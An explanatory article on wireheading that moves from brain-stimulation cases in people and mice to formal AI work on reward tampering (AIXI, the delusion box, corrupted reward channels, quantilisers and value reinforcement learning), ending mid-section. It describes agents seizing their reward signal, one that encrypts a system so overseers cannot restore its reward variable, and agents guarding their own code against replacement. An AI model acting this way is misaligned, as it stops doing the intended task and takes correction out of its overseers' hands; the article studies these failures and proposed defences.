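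Over the last two years covered by the case report, she became almost completely inactive. Her inactivity resembled that of wireheads in fiction, but she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, feelings of detachment from herself and bouts of compulsive water drinking. The current may have caused some of the inactivity directly. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, her left side became weak and numb and her verbal abilities declined. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Mind Hacks mentions a milder case from 2005, a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like sensation he got by switching his stimulator on and off.

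### "Wanting" and "liking"

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offer an explanation for why someone would beg to lose access to a pleasure and then demand it back. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, they argued from the late 1980s that reward has three separable parts. "Wanting" is the motivation to get a reward, "liking" is the pleasure of having it, and learning covers associations and predictions based on past rewards.

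They put the words in quotation marks because neither means quite what it does in ordinary speech. A person who wants a holiday has a goal in mind and can give reasons for it. "Wanting" is an urge triggered by cues, and people can feel it for things they see no reason to want. *True vignettes*, a collection of cases from Parkinson's clinics, includes the case of a woman who developed an interest in vacuum cleaners while taking a drug that mimics dopamine. She bought several, including one for her son, and kept inspecting them whenever she visited a department store, although she herself found the interest bizarre.

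*On the physiology of jouissance* describes how researchers separate craving ("wanting") from pleasure ("liking") in animals. They assess liking by watching a rat's face as it tastes a food, since some facial reactions to pleasant and unpleasant tastes are the same across species. They assess wanting by measuring how much effort the rat will spend to get the food. Interfering with dopamine leaves the rat's facial reactions to sugar unchanged, although a treatment that changed either wanting or liking should change the other if both came from one pleasure system. In people, raising dopamine is not enough to produce pleasant feelings.

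Increasing "liking" requires different targets. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes a network of small "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify an animal's pleasure in a sweet taste. He calls this network small and fragile, whereas the dopamine system behind "wanting" is large and robust. He suggests this may be one reason intense desires are more common than intense pleasures.

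The lever-pressing experiments therefore do not justify the name "pleasure centre". Pressing measures effort, so a high press rate shows strong "wanting" but does not measure "liking". Many of the best electrode sites probably excite dopamine cells, at least indirectly, and the hotspots only partly overlap with what researchers used to call the brain reward system, according to *The Experience of Pleasure*. Even a single small region can contain cells with different effects. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018), mice could activate one of two types of neuron in the same structure. They worked intensely to activate one type and were ambivalent about the other.

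Stimulation at some sites may still have caused pleasure. B-19 reported it, and erotic sensations started the woman's habit. But "wanting" explains the later part of her case much better than pleasure does. Nobody measured the two separately in either patient, so this remains an interpretation.

### Mice that switch on their own dopamine cells

Optogenetics lets researchers stimulate a single type of cell, which Olds's electrodes could not do. They use a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into those cells, then activate them with a laser through an implanted fibre. In Geneva, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues gave mice a lever that activated dopamine neurons in their own midbrains (*Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, 2015).

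All the mice learned to press the lever. They could have 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and soon they were using them all within the first hour. After a month without the laser, they still pressed the lever vigorously, although it now only turned on a light that used to come before the stimulation.

The team then paired every third stimulation with a half-second foot shock, set just high enough to stop mice pressing for sugar. Of 34 mice, 23 (68%) kept pressing almost as much as before, ten nearly stopped, and one fell in between. With the same shock, 5 of 22 mice kept pressing for cocaine and none of 13 for sugar. The mice that persisted with the laser were no less sensitive to pain than the others. They also did not work significantly harder for the laser when it required more presses, so a stronger appetite for it does not obviously explain their persistence.

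The persistent mice did have more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes involved in decisions. When the team damped these neurons in a new group of 16 mice, 5 persisted through the shocks, compared with 14 of the same mice without the damping. In 2018 the Geneva group traced the difference to the connection from this region to the dorsal striatum, which lies deeper in the brain. In that study, 60% of the mice persisted, according to NCCR-Synapsy's *Drugs of abuse*. Strengthening the connection made a mouse that had stopped become compulsive, and weakening it made a compulsive mouse stop. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, found strengthened synapses in the same part of the brain in mice that persisted with cocaine, so the change is not limited to laser stimulation.

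Researchers still dispute whether this circuit is the main cause of compulsion. In the Geneva account, the cortex actively drives the behaviour, but other studies of animals and people point towards habit and a loss of control by the prefrontal cortex. *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, by Lüscher and co-authors, describes this conflict. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds another candidate, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals respond to threats. Silencing it raised the number of persistent mice from 6 to 16 out of 20, but did not change how much they worked for the laser when there was no shock. Some mice may persist because punishment affects them less, rather than because they crave the laser more.

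The share of mice classed as persistent has also fallen, to 42% (52 of 124) in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026). The shock in that study was slightly stronger than the one used in 2015, which may explain part of the drop.

This newer study also offered mice a drop of fatty liquid as an alternative to the laser. When the stimulation was brief, 40% of 68 mice preferred the fat, 41% had no clear preference and 19% preferred the laser. With 15 times as many bursts, most of a group of 27 preferred the laser, but six kept choosing the fat even though they weren't hungry. Another 27 mice all preferred the long stimulation, but 18 of them switched to fat once the laser carried a risk of shock. Direct control of dopamine cells is a powerful reward, but some mice still preferred the fat.

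Shizgal discusses the idea that the estimated value of pressing climbs with every artificial burst of dopamine. Pascoli and colleagues tested this by giving 29 mice more than 500 extra trials over about a month. The dopamine response to the cue did not grow, and the mice that had shown no preference shifted slightly towards the fat. The test used only the brief stimulation, and a stronger one might have a different effect, but the simple version of the theory predicts growth in both cases.

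These experiments only weakly support the idea that an AI would rest once it controlled its reward. The woman with the dial had about as much control over her reward as any human patient on record, and for years she used it to seek more. When she eventually became inactive, she showed no sign of contentment. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found, in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, that mice pressing to stimulate dopamine neurons did not slow down as they would have with food. The parallel with AI is limited, since an AI's reward need not fade between presses, and an AI has no heartbeat for the current to disturb. Yet standard reinforcement learning has a rough counterpart to "wanting", in that reward makes behaviour more likely, but no counterpart to "liking". If a reward-driven machine is to feel or act as though it has had enough, its designers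 will probably have to build that in.

Differences between individuals are a problem for proposals to use idleness as a safety measure. The Geneva mice were nearly identical genetically and had the same training, yet some gave up the lever while others accepted shocks to keep pressing it.

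## Why a perfect reward maximiser would take the shortcut

Idealised agents with the same design all make the same choice, unlike the Geneva mice. Whether such an agent tampers with its reward depends on how much reward it can get by doing the task as intended, how much it would give up by tampering, and how heavily it discounts future reward.

### A worked example

An agent can do its job and receive a reward of 0.8 at every step. It can instead spend five steps tampering with its reward signal, receiving nothing during those steps and then 1 at every step forever. The intended reward is 0 from the moment the agent starts tampering, because it has stopped doing the job.

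With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the returns are:

$$\text{honest work: } \frac{0.8}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{tampering: } \frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, honest work returns 80 and tampering returns about 95, so the agent tampers. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, honest work returns 8 and tampering returns about 5.9, so the agent does the honest work. The returns are equal when $\gamma^5 = 0.8$, or $\gamma$ is about 0.956. The intended reward does not affect the agent's choice. When the agent tampers at $\gamma = 0.99$, its observed return rises by about 15, while the designers lose work worth 80 to them.

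The problem gets worse as an agent gives more weight to future reward. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has the same goal as the other one, but gives less weight to anything that happens after the fifth step. Designers often want a high discount factor because an agent needs one to carry out long projects. But at 0.99 this agent would go 22 steps without reward to gain control of its reward, and at 0.999 it would go more than 200.

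Raising the reward for honest work removes the incentive to tamper only if that reward comes very close to the maximum. Even at 0.95 a step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 does very slightly better by tampering. If a failed attempt loses the agent only the five steps, after which it goes back to work at 0.8, a 21% chance of success is enough to justify tampering at a discount factor of 0.99, and a 2% chance is enough at 0.999. If a failed attempt instead leads to a shutdown, with no reward ever again, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should tamper only if its chance of success is above 84%.

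If an agent can tamper with its reward signal without any setup, tampering maximises its reward whatever the discount factor. Africa and Ting (2025) prove this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* under three conditions: the tampering action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, no honest action produces more than some lower amount $r$ on average, and the tampering action is available in every situation. An agent that always tampers gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get. An agent that does one step of honest work first loses at least $1 - r$ on average and can never make it back. Few real agents can tamper at every moment, so it matters a great deal how hard it is to reach a situation where tampering is possible.

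### AIXI

The agent in the worked example already knows what tampering pays, but a real agent would have to find out. Researchers often study this problem with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could be turning its actions into the observations and rewards it receives. It discards any program that does not reproduce its experience so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. If $e_t$ is the next observation and reward together, then

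$$P(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t) \;\propto\; \sum_{q} 2^{-l(q)}$$

The sum covers every program $q$ that fits the history and produces $e_t$ after action $a_t$, and $l(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected return under these probabilities.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. If AIXI would tamper with its reward signal, more computing power and better learning will not by themselves stop a reward maximiser from doing so.

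AIXI learns about its task only through reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, not all rational agents. If AIXI ran the chess program with the sensor, two hypotheses would fit its early experience equally well: that it gets a point when it wins, and that it gets a point when the sensor reports a win. These make different predictions only if something interferes with the sensor. Once AIXI has evidence for the second hypothesis, the board position matters to it only as one way to make the sensor report a win. Yudkowsky made a similar argument before researchers formalised the problem. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

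AIXI is an odd model of a real machine in that it treats itself as acting on the world from outside. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist". They compare it to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them, and nothing that happens in the game can rewrite them.

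AIXI's reward signal is still vulnerable because it comes from the environment, and AIXI can consider programs in which certain actions fix the signal at 1. AIXI cannot properly represent that its own code is running on a computer inside that environment, so it might plan a very good attack on the sensor and cut off its own power in the process.

Majha and colleagues use the boundary between agent and environment to define vulnerability to wireheading. They call an agent dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the world. A partially embedded agent can also directly affect its reward signal, its reward function, its observations or its beliefs. $\Pi_D(q)$ and $\Pi_P(q)$ are the sets of policies that a dualistic agent and a partially embedded agent, respectively, would follow in an environment $q$. Leaving aside the simplest environments, a partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable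 if the two sets always differ. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if they never have a policy in common, which means that it always wireheads.

Because these definitions depend on behaviour, they apply whatever form an agent's internal goals take. But Majha and colleagues do not know how to tell reliably whether a vulnerable agent is strongly vulnerable. They also concede that an agent that uses its access to correct its designers' mistakes could count as wireheading.

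### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave several agents modelled on AIXI direct control over their own inputs. They did this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also supplies a program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

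$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that the box exists. The box stands for any real way an agent could control its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents that learn and plan in the same way but pursue different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
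|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box hides the world from it |

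The reward-seeking agent does not need to be certain that the box exists before using it. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box to output 1 gives an expected reward of at least $p$. Leaving the box alone gives at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which assumes the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is about 83% when $\bar r = 0.8$. The true threshold is usually lower, since this calculation assumes that the agent gets no reward if it is wrong about the box.

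The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it fakes success whenever that takes fewer steps than achieving it. Its designers, like those of the reward-seeker, made the mistake of defining success by what reaches the agent's sensors. Hibbard considers the delusion box a natural way to extend wireheading to agents without reward signals, and by that standard the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker both wirehead.

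The reward-seeker can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it still sees the world accurately. The other two agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. This is a strange recommendation for anyone who wants a particular job done, because a knowledge-seeking chess player would have no reason to keep playing once it had nothing left to learn from chess.

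Knowledge-seeking agents can also take a shortcut, which is to watch random noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) programmed three small versions of these agents and placed a tile that emitted random noise beside their starting position. Two of them valued improbable observations, so they watched the noise incessantly and stopped exploring. The third valued changes in its own beliefs, and it ignored the noise and explored normally. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker also favours improbable observations, but their paper treats the world as a deterministic program, which would contain no true noise.

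Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with few rigorous proofs. This hardly matters for the reward-seeker, because its case is so simple, but their reasoning about the other agents is looser.

### Agents that can lose their own code

An agent that cannot be damaged risks nothing by using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau therefore moved the agent's code into the environment, where both the agent and the environment could rewrite it. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is intact and 0 otherwise.

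They then compared the survival agent with the reward-seeker in a simplified case. The reward-seeker's code either stays as it is or is replaced by a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward-seeker uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton takes over. The reward-seeker therefore gets 1 exactly when the survival agent does, so the two will behave identically if both know their environment perfectly.

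A reward-seeking agent has a reason to do its job as long as its reward comes from the job. Once it has a box that lets it overwrite its reward, it needs nothing more from the outside world except protection for its code. It can still watch for threats, because it has overwritten only its reward.

The other agents have more trouble. A prediction-seeker must look at the real world to notice danger, but each look risks a wrong prediction. A goal-seeker may need to find a safe place before it uses the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the real goal would be dangerous, it may choose the box instead. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but it does not become a survival agent, because staying intact does not in itself teach it anything.

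The equivalence depends heavily on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the original agent would have no reason to resist being replaced, because it would lose nothing. So Ring and Orseau's argument shows that a reward maximiser will protect its code when it expects a change to reduce its reward, but not that every reward maximiser will try to survive. How far an agent would go to protect its code is disputed.

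### Corrupted reward channels

The delusion box gives the agent complete control of its inputs, but a reward can also be wrong because of a bug or a faulty sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cover all these cases with one model. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities of moving between states, an intended reward $\dot R(s)$ for each state, and a corruption function $C_s$. The agent sees only the observed reward:

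$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In a normal state, $C_s$ returns the intended reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function for the shower returns 1 whatever the intended reward is. The racing boat fits the same model, with a corruption function that raises the observed reward on the loop where the boat circles, so the model does not distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking.

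Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it gets than an agent that knew from the start which states were corrupt and which were good.

Their main negative result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If designers don't rule out any intended reward function or corruption function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the intended reward of each state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is changed to keep the observed rewards the same. No agent can tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. But the two intended rewards for any state add up to 1, so over $t$ steps the agent's intended reward across the two worlds totals $t$, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

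This means that either the robot's reward for standing in the shower or its reward for baking a cake may be false, and the robot cannot tell which from its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because when any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the intended one. The theorem is useful mainly because it requires designers to state their assumptions about the errors.

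Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states and assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state, stay there for as long as it likes, and find plenty of states with high intended reward. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can miss out on almost all the intended reward available. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two of them are, its average regret can still reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

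An agent that cares only about the intended reward, and treats the signal as evidence of it, can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state whose signal best indicates a high intended reward, but it cannot check whether that state is corrupt. Giving an agent the right goal therefore does not solve the problem if the reward signal is its only source of information about that goal.

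### Cross-checking and random choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which feedback lets an agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot might ask someone in the kitchen how much they want it to stand in the shower.

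In a small example, there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and each has a reward of 0 or 1. One agent can observe the reward of each state from both states, and both times it observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can trust what it observes. An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, and it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either value could be false, so the agent can rule out only that both are.

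More generally, suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's intended reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, in which case the majority must be right. Careful human evaluations meet the first condition if the agent can receive them in the laboratory, where its sensors are reliable. Stories about what people value may meet the second, since an agent can hear them in many places. Watching a person act often meets neither, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states. All of this assumes that the errors come from the agent's sensors, since receiving evaluations in more places does not help if the people giving them make the same mistake every time.

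When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can limit the damage by not maximising. A quantilising agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. In the easy environments described above, with $|S|$ states in total and a well-chosen threshold, its average regret is at most

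$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. Random choice helps because a maximiser heads for the highest observed reward, which is where an inflated signal is likely to be. Adding random actions does not have the same effect, since many different actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantilising agent in the boat race would have to give up about 20% of its score, because circling earned only that much more than winning. Avoiding actual wireheading might require a larger sacrifice, but it might also be easier, since few policies are likely to achieve wireheading. The guarantee is much weaker in environments where an agent cannot collect high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues consider the general version of the agent, which handles such environments, unsuitable for practical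 use.

They tested these ideas in a small grid. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a genuine reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action by trial and error, and with a softmax version that chooses better-looking actions more often but not always. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps:

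| Agent | Average observed reward | Average intended reward, 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.66–0.67 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

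Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was about as high as that of the quantilising agents, so designers who monitored only that signal would have seen nothing wrong. The quantilising agents' results varied widely between runs because they depended on which tile the agent happened to pick.

Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile exceed any of the three thresholds, so the choice of threshold should make no difference. An agent choosing evenly among those tiles would average an intended reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The actual results are close to these averages with two and four goal tiles, but far worse with one goal tile and the higher thresholds. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The experiment therefore supports random choice when there are several good options, but gives it much less support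 when there is only one.

### The AIXIjs demonstration

Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a program that runs small approximations of AIXI in a web browser. Majha and colleagues used its wireheading demonstration as the starting point for their grid experiments. In the standard setup, an agent searches a ten-by-ten maze for a dispenser that gives 100 points three-quarters of the time, and the agent loses a point for each move. The wireheading version adds the special blue tile, which makes every later reward enormous.

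The agent has a discount factor of 0.99 but plans only six steps ahead. It explores normally at first, looking for the dispenser. When the blue tile comes within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight to the tile. From then on every action gives it the maximum reward, and Aslanides reports that it "loses interest in doing anything useful".

This agent already knows the layout of the maze, apart from the position of the dispenser, so it does not have to discover the shortcut. The reward for tampering is also so large that no plausible discount factor would make honest work competitive. The demonstration is therefore of little use for understanding the trade-off in the worked example, but it does show that a limited planner can behave well for a while only because the opportunity to tamper is too far away for it to consider.

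### What the argument assumes

The formal argument needs an agent that plans, that has a model of its reward channel, and that values the reward signal itself.

Planning lets an agent tamper with its reward signal without ever having been rewarded for doing so. An agent that doesn't plan may never find a shortcut that takes five unrewarded steps, but it can still find others by accident. A Q-learning agent, which has no explicit model of its environment, reached the corrupt tile in Everitt and colleagues' grid by trial and error and settled on it. Removing an agent's ability to plan therefore protects only against shortcuts that it is unlikely to find by chance.

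An agent also has to work out what determines its reward. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine a program that its designers reward for keeping a computer system fast and secure. While examining a suspicious process, it notices that one variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It finds that it can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing this variable, and then starts encrypting the system so that nobody can change the variable back. Its training need not have mentioned tampering, because it found the variable while doing the monitoring its designers wanted.

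*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also contrasts simple agents, which may merely associate high reward with actions that satisfy people, with agents that understand the world better and may realise that they could control the reward directly. But ignorance is not a good safeguard. Hibbard points out that agents with inaccurate models have more basic problems than wireheading. His example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

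The assumption that the agent values the signal is the one that designers have most hope of changing. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of an action $a$ to a reward maximiser, in the simplest case of a single decision, as

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its estimate of the probability of receiving reward $r$ in that state. The state affects an action's score only by changing which rewards are likely. If the agent is nearly certain that disabling its sensor will produce a reward of 1, that action scores close to the maximum, whatever happens in the chess game. Over many steps, any history in which the signal always reads 1 is optimal for such an agent, regardless of what caused the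 signal.

A reward maximiser has a reason to protect its goal of receiving high rewards, but no reason to protect the particular reward function its designers wrote. It gains by replacing that function with one that always returns 1. Omohundro's argument that an advanced machine would protect its goals therefore does not rule out the shortcut. His chess machine left its counter alone because its goal was to win games.

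Everitt and Hutter compare the two kinds of agent to people deciding whether to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them the most pleasant delusions possible but make them useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would refuse. Designers can define either kind of agent in a line of mathematics, but it is much harder to specify a good utility function for the second kind, or to tell which kind a training process has produced.

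## Agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper

A reward maximiser tampers because it scores each possible future by the signal it expects to receive there. In most proposed fixes, the agent instead judges a future by its model of the world or by its current reward function, so it gives no credit to a future just because a captured sensor reports 1 forever. Other designs keep the signal but arrange training so that an action cannot raise its own score. All of these designs try to prevent tampering, which would also remove any chance that an over-capable agent tampers with its signal and then stops acting.

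### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Hibbard proposed what he called model-based utility functions in 2012. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, then applies its utility function to what the model contains. Everitt and Hutter write the value of an action to such an agent as

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

As before, $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the action leads to state $s$. Unlike the reward maximiser's formula, this one does not include the reward $r$ or its probability.

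Suppose the chess program wins 60% of the games it tries to win, but only 10% of those in which it captures the sensor instead. A reward maximiser values capturing the sensor at 1, because the sensor would then report a win, and playing at 0.6. If the program instead assigns a utility of 1 to a won game and 0 to anything else, it values capturing the sensor at 0.1 and playing at 0.6. It still predicts that the captured sensor would report a win, but the report doesn't affect its utility.

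Hibbard says this is also why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife. He cares about them now, so he counts that future as bad.

Everitt and Hutter found that an agent with a utility function over states of the world can still wirehead. Its sensors are part of the world, so the function can give its highest score to states in which a sensor reads 1. The design works only if utility depends on things outside the agent's sensors, such as the chessboard. Designers also have to write the function by hand, which is difficult for a vague goal such as making people happy. They then have to apply it to the agent's internal picture of the world, which they may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network.

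Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent with a good utility function might still wirehead because one of its components does. He imagines an agent with separate modules for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting outcomes, rating those outcomes and choosing a plan. The designers want the choosing module to pick good plans, but its code may only require it to obtain high ratings. If it became far more capable than the other modules, it could choose plans that eventually rewire the rating module to give higher ratings, and then protect that module so that the high ratings continue.

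This could happen only if the choosing module worked towards future ratings, because a module that just picks the best-rated plan available gains nothing from higher ratings later. Armstrong's argument is best read as a warning about how designers train the parts of an agent, especially parts that learn from long-run scores.

### Learning the utility function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning is meant to spare designers from writing the utility function themselves. The agent starts with a set of candidate functions, gives each a probability $C(u)$, and treats reward as evidence about which is right. If it receives a reward of 1 in some state, it rules out every candidate that gives that state a different score. It values an action by the utility it expects, using the probabilities it will hold after seeing the reward:

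$$\sum_{s,r} \bar u(s,r)\, B(r \mid s)\, B(s \mid a)$$

Here $\bar u(s,r)$ is the average score that the candidates give state $s$, weighted by their probabilities after a reward of $r$.

This is not enough to prevent wireheading. After a reward of $r$, every surviving candidate gives the state a score of $r$, so the expected utility is also $r$ and the agent makes the same choices as a reward maximiser.

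Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost game, and can set its sensor to any value. The agent has two candidate utility functions, both of which score the neutral position at 0. The sensible one, with probability 2/3, scores a loss at −1, and the perverse one, with probability 1/3, scores it at 1. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose with the sensor fixed at 1, because that reward rules out the sensible function and leaves the one that scores a loss at 1. The plan is therefore worth 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

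Their solution is to allow an action only if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the agent's probability of receiving $r$, and the right side is its current probability that the state deserves $r$. If the sensor is set to always read 1, the player is certain to receive 1 after a loss but thinks there is only a one-third chance that a loss deserves it, so the rule forbids the plan. With an unmodified sensor, the two sides are equal. Losing then has an expected utility of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the player prefers the neutral position.

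Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule simply values an action at

$$\sum_{s} \bar u(s)\, B(s \mid a)$$

Here $\bar u(s)$ is the same average, weighted by the candidates' probabilities $C(u)$ before the reward arrives. The agent therefore judges each state by its current beliefs about the right utility function. It can still learn, because an actual reward can change its beliefs, but it cannot choose an action to push those beliefs in a particular direction. Similarly, deciding to look in the fridge should not convince anyone that there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should.

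The rule's main attraction is that designers don't have to list every way of tampering. In a toy test, agents chose among 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent worked out its starting probabilities from two states known to have accurate sensors, and under most settings the rule then allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

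The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter do not know how well the result holds if the two sides match only approximately. The test also allows some tampering. In the neutral position both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the chess player may fix its sensor at 0 there, though it gains nothing by this. A more serious problem is the candidate function "whatever the sensor reports is good", which fits every possible reward. No evidence can rule it out, so designers must exclude it or give it a very low probability at the start.

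Learned goals can also go wrong when the evidence is human behaviour. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, an agent infers what a person wants from what the person does. This does not always prevent wireheading, although some people expected it to because the agent uses its observations only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues gave a counterexample in their 2017 work on corrupted rewards. In it, an agent misreads its supervisor's actions in one state. The supervisor tries to leave, but the agent sees a decision to stay, concludes that the supervisor likes it there, and stays too. If the supervisor can never choose to enter that state from elsewhere, their behaviour in other states cannot correct the mistake. The agent ends up no better off than the robot in the shower, even though it has the right aim.

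### Judging the future by the present reward function

Designers can also keep an ordinary reward function and change which version of it the agent consults. Schmidhuber met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was for the program to simulate possible futures and score them with the reward function it has at the moment of deciding. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-reward-function optimisation. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function then in force, an ordinary agent and a current-reward-function agent deciding at time $k$ maximise, respectively,

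$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in a subscript. An agent that replaces its reward function with one that always returns 1 maximizes the first sum, but the replacement adds nothing to the second because that sum is still computed with the old function.

The swap could still matter indirectly, by changing what the agent does later. Everitt and colleagues trace such effects with causal influence diagrams, which draw the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. The agent may have no such incentive even when the chain exists.

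Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

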